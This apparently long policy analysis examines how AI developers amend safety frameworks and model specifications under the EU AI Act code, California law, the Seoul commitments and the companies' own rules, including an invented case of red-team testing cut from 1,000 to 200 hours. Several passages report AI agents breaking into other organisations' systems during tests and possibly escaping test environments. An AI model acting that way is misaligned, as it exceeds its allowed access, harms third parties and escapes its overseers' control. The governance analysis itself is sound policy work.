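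Under Measure 1.4, a company gives the AI Office unredacted access to each update within five business days of confirming it. For most changes, the AI Office is notified after the fact, because the company can start applying the new version immediately after confirming it. If the company schedules the change for a later date, the AI Office will hear of it in advance.

A slow approval process delays the change as well as the notice. Until the company confirms the new text, Measure 1.2 requires it to implement the old framework. A team that follows a draft before then is departing from the framework, and the company should record that in its next assessment.

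### Model reports and public summaries

A framework covers a company's models in general. The company must also give the AI Office a Model Report for each model. In it, the company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable, when this reasoning would no longer hold, and how it decided to proceed. It also describes the safeguards and test results, and must include or link to the model specification.

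Measure 7.6 requires a company to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's reasoning has been materially undermined. The listed examples include new capabilities, new uses, serious incidents and better test methods. They don't include a change to the framework, but the list is not exhaustive. For example, the report's reasoning may no longer hold if it relies on a safeguard that the company later drops from its framework.

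Normally the company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the updated report. But if it deliberately changes a model that is already on the market, it must redo the full risk assessment and finish the report before the changed model becomes available. Removing a filter from a released model would probably count as such a change, since the glossary treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model. This is the closest the code comes to a waiting period, but the company does the assessment itself and has five business days after confirming the updated report to share it with the AI Office.

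For its most capable models, a company must also provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. Each updated report must include its own changelog.

Measure 7.7 requires the company to provide the first report by the time it places the model on the market. The company may redact only what national security laws require. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must then provide an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any information about major changes in the risk landscape.

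The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summarised versions of their frameworks, reports and updates only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Signatories may remove material that would undermine safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The measure sets no deadline and does not explicitly require companies to publish the changelog. A company need not publish a summary of its framework if all its models qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, a safe reference model.

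California law requires large developers to publish more than this, so the measure matters most for documents that companies keep specifically for European compliance and for developers the California law does not cover.

### A safety test cut from 1,000 hours to 200

In an invented example, a company's framework requires hired attackers to spend 1,000 hours trying to get past a model's filters before the company releases any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company has such a model ready, and the attackers have worked for 200 hours. On a Monday, the board's risk committee lowers the requirement to 200 hours, and the company releases the model on Wednesday.

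| Day | What the developer does | What the AI Office has | What the public has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, day 0 | Confirms the new framework | The old framework | A summary of the old framework |
| Wednesday, day 2 | Releases the model | The old framework and a full or interim Model Report | The old summary and the model |
| Monday, day 7 | Reaches the deadline for access to the new framework | The new text, the date of the change and the reasons | The old summary and the model |
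| Wednesday, day 23 | Reaches the deadline for a delayed Model Report | The new framework and the full report | The old summary and the model |
| No fixed day | Publishes a new summary, if necessary for managing risk | The same documents | A new summary, possibly without the number |

The AI Office might notice the change on day 2. A full Model Report must describe how the company conducted its evaluations, so an official who knew the old framework could see that the attackers had worked for 200 hours instead of 1,000. An interim report is less likely to reveal this, because it contains the company's reasons for proceeding but not detailed documentation of its tests and safeguards.

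By day 7, when the model has been in use for five days, the AI Office knows both numbers and the company's explanation. It also has some evidence about the company's motives. Measure 1.1 requires the framework to estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, so an official can check whether the company relaxed a rule shortly before it expected the rule to apply.

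Outsiders may never learn about the 1,000 hours from the European documents, because a summary that says only "external specialists test our safeguards before release" would be accurate both before and after the change. A company that uses the same framework in California would have to publish the new text there and, if the change is material, its reasons within 30 days. Under both sets of rules, the regulator in Brussels would get the full text first, and everyone else would get a possibly redacted version about three weeks later. If the company keeps a separate document for each jurisdiction, the public would get the new text only if the change also appears in the Californian document.

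### Limits on what a developer may change

Besides notice, the code requires a signatory's framework to be "state-of-the-art", and Measure 4.2 forbids the signatory from proceeding with a model whose risks are unacceptable.

The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. So a signatory is not supposed to fall below the methods its leading competitors accept, and must also keep up with progress. If the other large developers all tested their filters for 1,000 hours, the AI Office could argue that a company that cut its requirement to 200 hours had broken Measure 1.3.

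That argument depends on an established benchmark, and many safeguards don't have one. The standard may also fall if several developers weaken the same practice, since what they accept helps define what is best. Research and governance outside the industry also count towards the state of the art, which limits this effect but makes the standard harder to define. The code's introduction allows a signatory to use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk that way, and encourages more efficient methods that achieve equal or better safety. A company that had found a faster way to test its filters could defend the cut to 200 hours on that second ground.

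Vague wording is a loophole here too, because a framework needs only a "high-level description" of many of its processes. If the company had left the 1,000 hours out of its framework, it could reduce the testing without updating the framework, although its Model Report would still have to describe the tests.

Measure 4.2 limits the effect of larger changes. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting access, or withholding or recalling the model. A company that deletes its promise to pause therefore still has a similar obligation as long as it follows the code. Anthropic's revision of February 2026, for example, did not change what Measure 4.2 requires.

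The rule's weakness is that Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and explain in the framework why these keep the risk acceptable. A company that finds its new model unacceptable under the old criteria can revise them, confirm the update and find the same model acceptable, while formally complying with Measure 4.2.

The code makes this harder. The criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. The company also has to justify to the AI Office how the revised criteria keep the risk acceptable, which will be difficult if only the launch date has changed. Because the measure concerns risks "stemming from" the company's own model, a company that points to a rival's equally dangerous release would have to argue that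 its own adds little to the existing danger.

Every signatory must also address four risks and define capability tiers for each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the code appeared, but a signatory cannot drop harmful manipulation from the framework it uses to comply with the code.

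Overall, the code limits companies' ability to delete parts of a framework more than their ability to weaken them. The AI Office can fairly easily show that a risk or a required element is missing, but it needs technical evidence to show that a number is too low or a margin too thin. Until it has that evidence, the company can apply its own judgment.

### Whether the AI Office can object

A company does not need the AI Office's approval to update its framework, and it does not have to wait for the office's reply once it has confirmed a change. The AI Office can raise concerns informally, for example in the taskforce of signatories that it chairs. If the company ignores them, the office can only respond by using its enforcement powers under the AI Act.

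Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92 if the information is insufficient. An implementing regulation of 20 July 2026, which the law firm Sorainen summarised, sets the procedure for these evaluations, including access to models.

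The Commission can then ask for changes. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows three kinds of request. First, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. This clause does not include Article 55, the basis for safety frameworks. Second, the Commission can request mitigation measures, but only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Third, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate.

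Article 93 therefore contains no simple power to order a company to restore a deleted clause. In the 200-hour example, the AI Office could ask why the company shortened the test, attack the filters itself, and request stronger ones if the filters fail. The Commission could also seek a fine on the ground that the company no longer mitigates the risk adequately, as Article 55 requires. A breach of the code would support this claim but not prove it, because the code is voluntary. In each case, the dispute would be about the model and its safeguards, and the framework would serve as evidence.

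One provision of the AI Act could bind a developer more firmly. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider, and the Commission can issue a decision that makes the provider's commitments from that dialogue binding (text reproduced at ai-act-law.eu). If the Commission made a promise of 1,000 hours of testing binding, the company could no longer release itself from it by editing its framework.

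So far the AI Office has mainly requested information, and it sent its first formal requests in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The safety questions concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The Commission did not publicly identify the recipients.

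The requests followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape from a test environment. Article 55 refers to risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its release and use, which suggests that the act does cover them. The answer matters for framework changes because many of the frameworks' rules apply to testing and internal use.

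On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The last question is close to a review of framework updates, but it concerns how companies responded to incidents, not whether they may loosen a rule. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

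By early December 2026, there was no public report of the AI Office objecting to a framework update. But the office receives updates in confidence and could have raised objections the same way.

### Confidential notice and public notice

The best argument for notifying a regulator confidentially is that it can see details the public should not. An exact description of how a company's filters work, or of the attackers they cannot stop, would help attackers, so a company that must publish everything has a good reason to write vaguely. Under the code, a company can give the AI Office the details because the act requires officials to protect confidential information. Officials can then judge a change from the actual numbers instead of a redacted page.

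The AI Office, as an expert regulator, can also do more with a notice than most readers could. It receives frameworks from all the signatories that have such models, so it can see when one company's safeguards fall behind the others'. It can also demand more documents and test the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office's work and people who work with AI providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool.

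The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on whether companies use confidential channels. On 31 July, Commission officials said that both companies had told them of incidents before these became public, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported. In November, Virkkunen said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A framework update is easier to report than an incident because the company always knows that it has made one. But the press could fill gaps in incident reporting because other organisations noticed the damage, and no one outside the company may be able to notice an unreported change to a confidential framework.

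Confidential notice is also useful only if the regulator has time to read it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. An understaffed office might file a changelog without comparing it with the previous version. If the changelog were public, researchers, competitors and former employees could make the comparison for free.

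In November 2026 Pour Demain joined The Future Society and CeSIA in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. Readers of a published framework cannot check most claims about testing either, but they can point out contradictions and ask why the regulator has not acted. When only the AI Office has the full text, outsiders cannot judge the company's decision or the AI Office's response.

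Publishing the weak points of a filter could help an attacker, so the argument for keeping them secret is strong. The argument is weak for changes whose disclosure would not help an attacker, such as a company dropping its promise to pause or moving the final decision on a release from its board to its chief executive. Measure 10.2 treats both kinds of change alike, letting the company decide, at least initially, whether the public needs to know.

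## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own amendment rules

California's law and the EU code apply to only some developers. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, cover a wider group but are much looser. The sixteen included Meta, which has not signed the EU code, and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* puts the total at 20.

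### The Seoul sentence on changes

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In it, the companies acknowledge that the science is still developing and that their approaches "may evolve in the future". They promise that when this happens, they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates".

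The Seoul promise applies to changes of approach, whether or not the company edits a document. Suppose a company's framework mentions "external testing where appropriate", and the company stops hiring external testers. It has not modified its framework, so California's duty to publish and justify does not arise. But its approach has changed, so under the Seoul text it must explain the change publicly. The text also covers every change, since it has no qualifier like "material", and it requires companies to give reasons.

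The Seoul commitments leave almost everything else open. They set no deadline, so a company that explains a change a year later has arguably met its commitment. A blog post, a changelog or a paragraph in a report on a new model could each count as a public update. The updates are for the general public, and no government or other body is responsible for receiving them, comparing them with earlier texts or noticing that one is missing. The commitments are voluntary and set no penalty.

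It is also unclear how much a company may change. In paragraph IV, the signatories commit not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set. A company that deletes its promise to pause seems to break that commitment. However, according to the sentence before the promise of transparency, the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" may evolve, and those paragraphs include paragraph IV. On a generous reading, a signatory may abandon any of the eight paragraphs as long as it publicly explains why. On a stricter reading, only the methods may evolve, and the three outcomes they serve stay fixed. The stricter reading fits the document's purpose better, but nobody has the authority to decide which reading is correct.

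Paragraph II comes closest to a duty to consult. Companies should define their risk thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". A company that raises a threshold is redefining it, so it should arguably seek input again.

### Exceptions for risk and commercial secrets

The third outcome in the commitments is that companies' approaches are "appropriately transparent" to outsiders. Under paragraph VII, a company must be open about how it implements the first six paragraphs, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company itself decides whether an exception applies. It should still share the details it withholds with trusted actors such as its home government, "as appropriate".

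The sentence on changes has no such exception. A company could argue that its reasons for a change are part of how it implements its commitments, so paragraph VII lets it keep some of them secret. This is plausible for a reason such as "attackers have found a way past this filter", but less so for one such as "our competitors have stopped doing this", which the company could safely publish.

Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in judging whether the framework is adequate and whether the company adheres to it. A company that involves no outsiders can therefore comply by saying so.

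### Amendment clauses in six frameworks

At least Anthropic and OpenAI have amendment rules that are more specific than the Seoul text. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published frameworks or drafts in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, the deadline set in the Seoul text. Those documents mostly state an intention to revise. Google DeepMind planned periodic reviews and expected its framework to change substantially. Meta planned updates based on what it learned from models in use, and xAI intended to publish updates. Microsoft's framework went further and called for a discussion of possible improvements every six months and a review of each update by its Chief Responsible AI Officer. Google DeepMind and xAI have since revised their documents.

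| Framework | Who may change it | Whose approval or advice | When the public hears | Old versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose | Board approves, consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | On or before the effective date | All online, though the policy promises only the current one |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group advises; the board can reverse decisions | No fixed time; the new version includes a changelog | The 2023 version was still online when the new one appeared |
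| Microsoft, February 2025 | The company | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Not promised |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The company | No approver named for revisions | No fixed time | Not promised |
| Meta, February 2025 | The company | No approver named for revisions | No fixed time | Not promised |
| xAI, February 2025 draft | The company | No approver named for revisions | No fixed time | Not promised |

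Only Anthropic's clause guarantees that the public will have the new text by the time it applies, though it allows publication on the same day, which leaves no time to object. As of May 2026, Anthropic's website listed every version since 2023 but had redlines (copies with the changes marked) for only four of the eight. It had none for the February 2026 rewrite, where readers would have needed one most. A redline of a complete rewrite may be hard to read, and the company linked to a separate explanation instead.

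California law requires large developers to follow the amendment procedures in their own frameworks, so a company with a vague amendment clause has less to comply with.

### Changes the clauses don't reach

An amendment clause applies when a company edits the document that contains it, but Anthropic and OpenAI can both change much of what they do without editing their documents.

Anthropic now divides its plans among three kinds of document with different rules for changes. Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy need a board vote, but under the policy, changes to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for better safeguards, do not. Anthropic describes these goals as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and promises to try not to lower one merely because it cannot reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of goals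 that the company has completed or substantially changed. One of these was to build an internal method for finding ways past its filters on chemical and biological weapons that would do at least as well as the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. The company reached this goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October.

The third kind of document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to describe the safeguards actually in place. The company must either keep to that description or report any difference, generally in the next report, so outsiders may not learn that a safeguard was weakened until months later. The policy does say that the company should make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on changes to the policy since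 the previous report.

Anthropic can also avoid the clause through its interpretation of the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and no rule requires the company to publish them. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing a model's autonomy. One reading of the old text would have required a formal policy update for this, but nobody outside the company could have raised the question before the disclosure. Anthropic considered the new tests better and resolved the ambiguity in the next version.

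OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards without amending the framework if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then stay more protective than the rival and share information that supports its claim to be so, but the framework sets no deadline for sharing it.

In August 2026, OpenAI made its practices stricter before it changed its framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced new requirements for isolating and monitoring models during training, after the attack on Hugging Face and signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It described changes "we have already made" and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework later. The announcement is a good example of the public, reasoned explanation of a changed approach called for in the Seoul sentence.

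In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. By August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra had reached one, and the update had not appeared. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The posts listed from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page include a new Model Spec but no new Preparedness Framework. The published rules in force during that time were split between the 2025 framework and a blog post that has no amendment clause.

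### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

When the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change to Anthropic's policy, the board can veto it.

Anthropic's board must consult the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust on changes but may overrule them, and it need not publish their advice. As Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, though Anthropic selected the first ones. They elect some of the directors, a share designed to grow into a majority. Trustees who strongly oppose a change can therefore act through the directors they elect, but those directors owe duties to the company and may disagree with them.

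The Trust has more power over Risk Reports than over amendments to the policy. It approves the choice of outside reviewers and can demand an outside review of a report. When the company's argument for going ahead with a model depends heavily on a comparison with the risks that competitors already create, the Trust and the board must both approve the report. However, the trustees cannot block an amendment that would take this approval power away from them.

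Critics doubt that these checks would hold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi counts the board and the Trust among the "veto points" for big advances in capability, but says the policy as a whole rests on trust because the company can change its contents at any time. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* doubts that the Trust is a meaningful check in practice. The commenter also thinks the law leaves the board considerable freedom. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. In the commenter's view, the board could dismiss the chief executive at great cost to shareholders and still win in court, if it had considered the shareholders' interests through a reasonable process.

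Shareholder pressure may soon increase. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that the company began presenting its planned stock market listing to investors on 10 November 2026. Directors of a listed company can still refuse to weaken a safety rule, but they would have to justify the cost to many more shareholders.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of internal safety leaders who review safeguards before a release. The company's leadership appoints its members. On changes to the Preparedness Framework, too, the group only makes recommendations, which the leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects. The group cannot veto a change, but it decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model.

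The Safety and Security Committee, which is separate from management, oversees safety on behalf of the board. It can review decisions and demand reports, and since 2024 it has had the power to delay releases. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, it has been a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and appoints its directors. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions, presumably including changes to the framework. But a change does not have to wait for the committee, so a weaker safeguard adopted by the leadership applies until the board intervenes.

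Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on a model, except for very sensitive information. An employee who learns that leadership overruled the group could raise a concern internally. The framework includes no promise to give the public the same summary.

Neither company has announced that any of these bodies refused a change to a framework, but this is weak evidence that none ever has. A chief executive who expects a refusal will probably withdraw or soften the proposal first, and a changelog records only the version that passed. The trustees could speak publicly in the Trust's commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Outsiders would learn more from a sentence there on whether the trustees had advised against any policy change than they can from the changelog.

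### Is approval inside the company authorization?

Anthropic's procedure meets the minimum definition of authorization, because a change takes effect only if a body other than its proposers approves it. OpenAI's does not, because the leadership can adopt a change that its advisers oppose, and the board can only reverse it afterwards. A director who is merely unconvinced can hold up a proposal that needs a vote, but someone on the board must take the initiative to reverse a decision already in force.

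Still, the board's approval gives outsiders less assurance than it might seem to. Anthropic's chief executive proposes changes and also sits on the board that votes on them. The other directors rely on management for much of their information about the models. A looser rule may protect the company's revenue while the added risk falls mostly on other people. The board can also rewrite the amendment clause itself. These facts don't show that the directors are dishonest, and they may well have stopped bad proposals, but outsiders cannot tell whether the board examined a change closely or approved it with little scrutiny.

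Anthropic's policy has one provision that would help, an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check that the board consulted the Trust and then voted, and that the company published the text on time. But the review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so a bad change would pass if the company documented that it had followed the procedure.

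Approval rules also protect only what the text promises, so strengthening them adds little when the text is vague. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as better organised than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because it generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards.

### The companies' case for deciding themselves

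The companies can give several good reasons for keeping approval of amendments internal. One is that directors and senior safety staff can see unredacted test results, security plans and release schedules, which an outside approver would need time and clearance to study. Anthropic notes that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" even for outside reviews of its Risk Reports, and it treats these reviews, which are only advisory, as an experiment. Finding a body competent to hold a veto would be even harder.

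Requiring outside approval could also slow a company's response. OpenAI paused some work immediately after the Hugging Face attack and introduced stricter isolation over the following weeks. If every change had needed an outside signature, the company might have spent part of that time waiting. This is a strong argument against requiring approval for stricter rules, but a much less persuasive one against requiring it only for weaker rules. Some changes, such as replacing one test with another, are hard to classify as either.

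Experience with rigid rules also counts in the companies' favour. Reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, which gave its teams time to do them better, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. An approver that insisted on the original deadline would have made the tests worse.

Anthropic's argument about competition is the hardest to answer. If one company alone accepted an outside veto, it could be bound to a burdensome rule while its rivals dropped theirs. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties decide whether the safety arguments of all the leading developers are adequate, but it argues that it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations alone. This is a reason to apply an approval rule to all the companies at once, but it gives outsiders no additional reason to rely on a company's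 own board in the meantime.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and Microsoft did not sign it. The reported terms do not mention changes to safety frameworks. A company could ask its new committee to approve such changes and its auditor to check when they took effect, but the terms do not require either.

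## Changes to model specifications and constitutions

Neither California law nor the EU code gives the public a general right to be told when a developer changes its model specification. California's duty to publish and justify changes applies to safety frameworks, so it covers a specification only when a framework relies on one. The EU code requires signatories to give the AI Office a specification for each of their most capable models, but does not require a separate changelog for it. What the public learns therefore depends largely on what developers choose to disclose. OpenAI discloses a lot, and its October 2026 revision is a good test of how much readers can learn from a changelog.

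### When a specification falls under California law

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "Our models refuse to help with biological weapons, as our model specification requires." The developer later edits the specification so that its models answer some questions about biological weapons from customers who describe themselves as vaccine researchers, but does not change the framework.

The Attorney General could argue that the developer has modified its framework, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content and this framework takes one of its protocols from the specification. If changes to that protocol didn't count, a developer could move its safeguards into the specification and loosen them there without notice. The developer could respond that the act refers only to the framework and that the specification is a separate document with a different purpose. OpenAI, for example,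 treats its Preparedness Framework and its Model Spec as addressing different questions.

The Attorney General has the better argument when the framework names the specification as a safeguard. The argument is much weaker when the framework never mentions the specification, even if it bans help with weapons of mass destruction.

The effect of editing the specification also depends on how the framework cites it. If the framework cites a version by date, the developer must keep following the old refusal rule until it amends the framework. If the framework cites "our current specification", the developer can argue that it has complied all along, and the Attorney General has to show that the edit itself modified the framework.

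SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any document, including a model specification. But a specification mostly describes how the developer intends its models to behave, so an outsider would struggle to show that a rule in it was a false statement about what the models do.

### What the EU code requires in a Model Report

Measure 7.1 of the EU code requires a company to give the AI Office any specification of how it intends the model to operate, along with information about the model's design, training, uses and versions. The specification includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank different kinds of principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. Users normally cannot see the system prompt, so the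 AI Office may receive more than a company's public specification contains.

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires companies to keep the report up to date, but editing the specification does not by itself require an update. Dropping a refusal rule would require one if the company's argument that the risks are acceptable depended on that rule, while adding a rule on humour would not. If the company also retrains a released model to follow the new text, the stricter procedure for deliberate changes to a model applies. Other edits can wait for the next regular update.

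The code allows a company to supply its specification as a link. OpenAI keeps each version at its own dated address and the latest one at the main address. A link to the main address would always lead officials to the current text, but it would not alert them to changes, and the report might rely on a sentence that OpenAI has since deleted. A link to a dated version would preserve the text the report relied on, but officials would have to look for later versions themselves.

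### How OpenAI publishes and approves changes

OpenAI published the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024 and has revised it seven times, five times in 2025 and twice in 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). OpenAI publishes the source text, a changelog, and an archive of all versions since February 2025 on GitHub. Anyone can use software to compare two versions and find the changes, including any edits that OpenAI did not log.

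OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce revisions as well, usually in a few paragraphs. Some revisions also get a blog post, though OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* does not commit the company to one for every update.

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) committed to letting people see the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, mainly through the Spec. It also promised further transparency when it adapts behaviour "in significant ways" by other means, such as system prompts or changes required by local law. These commitments cover OpenAI's own consumer products, including ChatGPT, but not the products that other companies build on its models. They set no deadline, and OpenAI decides which changes are significant.

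Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and dozens of people have written parts of it. OpenAI says a "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text, with contributions from research, safety, policy, legal and other staff. Wide review probably catches mistakes, and OpenAI reports that writing down trade-offs precisely often leads to real consensus. But the process as described falls short of authorization even inside the company, because it does not identify who decides when consensus fails or require the approvers to be people who did not write the change.

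### The 2025 survey of over 1,000 people

OpenAI has also tried consulting the public. In August 2025, its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their native language.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, each with four possible answers. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions and taken the fourth from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Model Spec, but the prompts came from parts of it that OpenAI considered plausibly subjective, such as those on fairness and on presenting different points of view.

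To compare these preferences with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the text. Participants agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence of public support than it appears. It measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might read it differently. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'.

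OpenAI then used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed edits. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtler preferences, such as how participants wanted the model to handle an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method could process far more responses.

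OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. Reviewers considered risks that rankings of individual answers could not reveal, such as large-scale, individually targeted political persuasion. OpenAI warned that changes to its highest-ranking rules were less likely to pass. It published the next version of the Spec on 12 September 2025, and the release note credits public input for "several other improvements" without listing them.

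The survey was a consultation in which OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and made the decisions. OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so it could not confirm that the edits matched what they meant. It published the data, which lets other researchers test its interpretation.

### Anthropic's constitution and other developers

Anthropic describes its January 2026 constitution for Claude as provisional and expects parts of it to prove mistaken. It sought comments on the text from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The constitution also commits Anthropic to explaining its reasoning to Claude and developing ways for Claude to express disagreement. The January text does not require a board vote, waiting period or changelog for amendments. Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy do require a board vote, so lengthening a testing interval in that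 policy would take a more formal process than rewriting Claude's core values.

Changes to the constitution are also harder to log. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. When OpenAI moves a rule from one level of authority to another, a reader can work out what users may now override. If Anthropic rewrote a paragraph on what it means to care about someone, readers could not learn from a log of the new wording what Anthropic expected Claude to do differently.

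Few other developers publish anything comparable. Google has published short policy guidelines for its Gemini app. In May 2025, xAI began posting Grok's system prompts on GitHub, after someone edited one without authorization and Grok started raising South African politics in unrelated conversations. Published prompts make such edits visible, but they don't include the developer's reasons or describe what the model learned in training, so they cannot replace a specification.

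### OpenAI's revision of 29 October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced the Model Spec of 18 August. OpenAI's general reason, given in the accompanying blog post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to act sensibly when their instructions do not cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human oversight.

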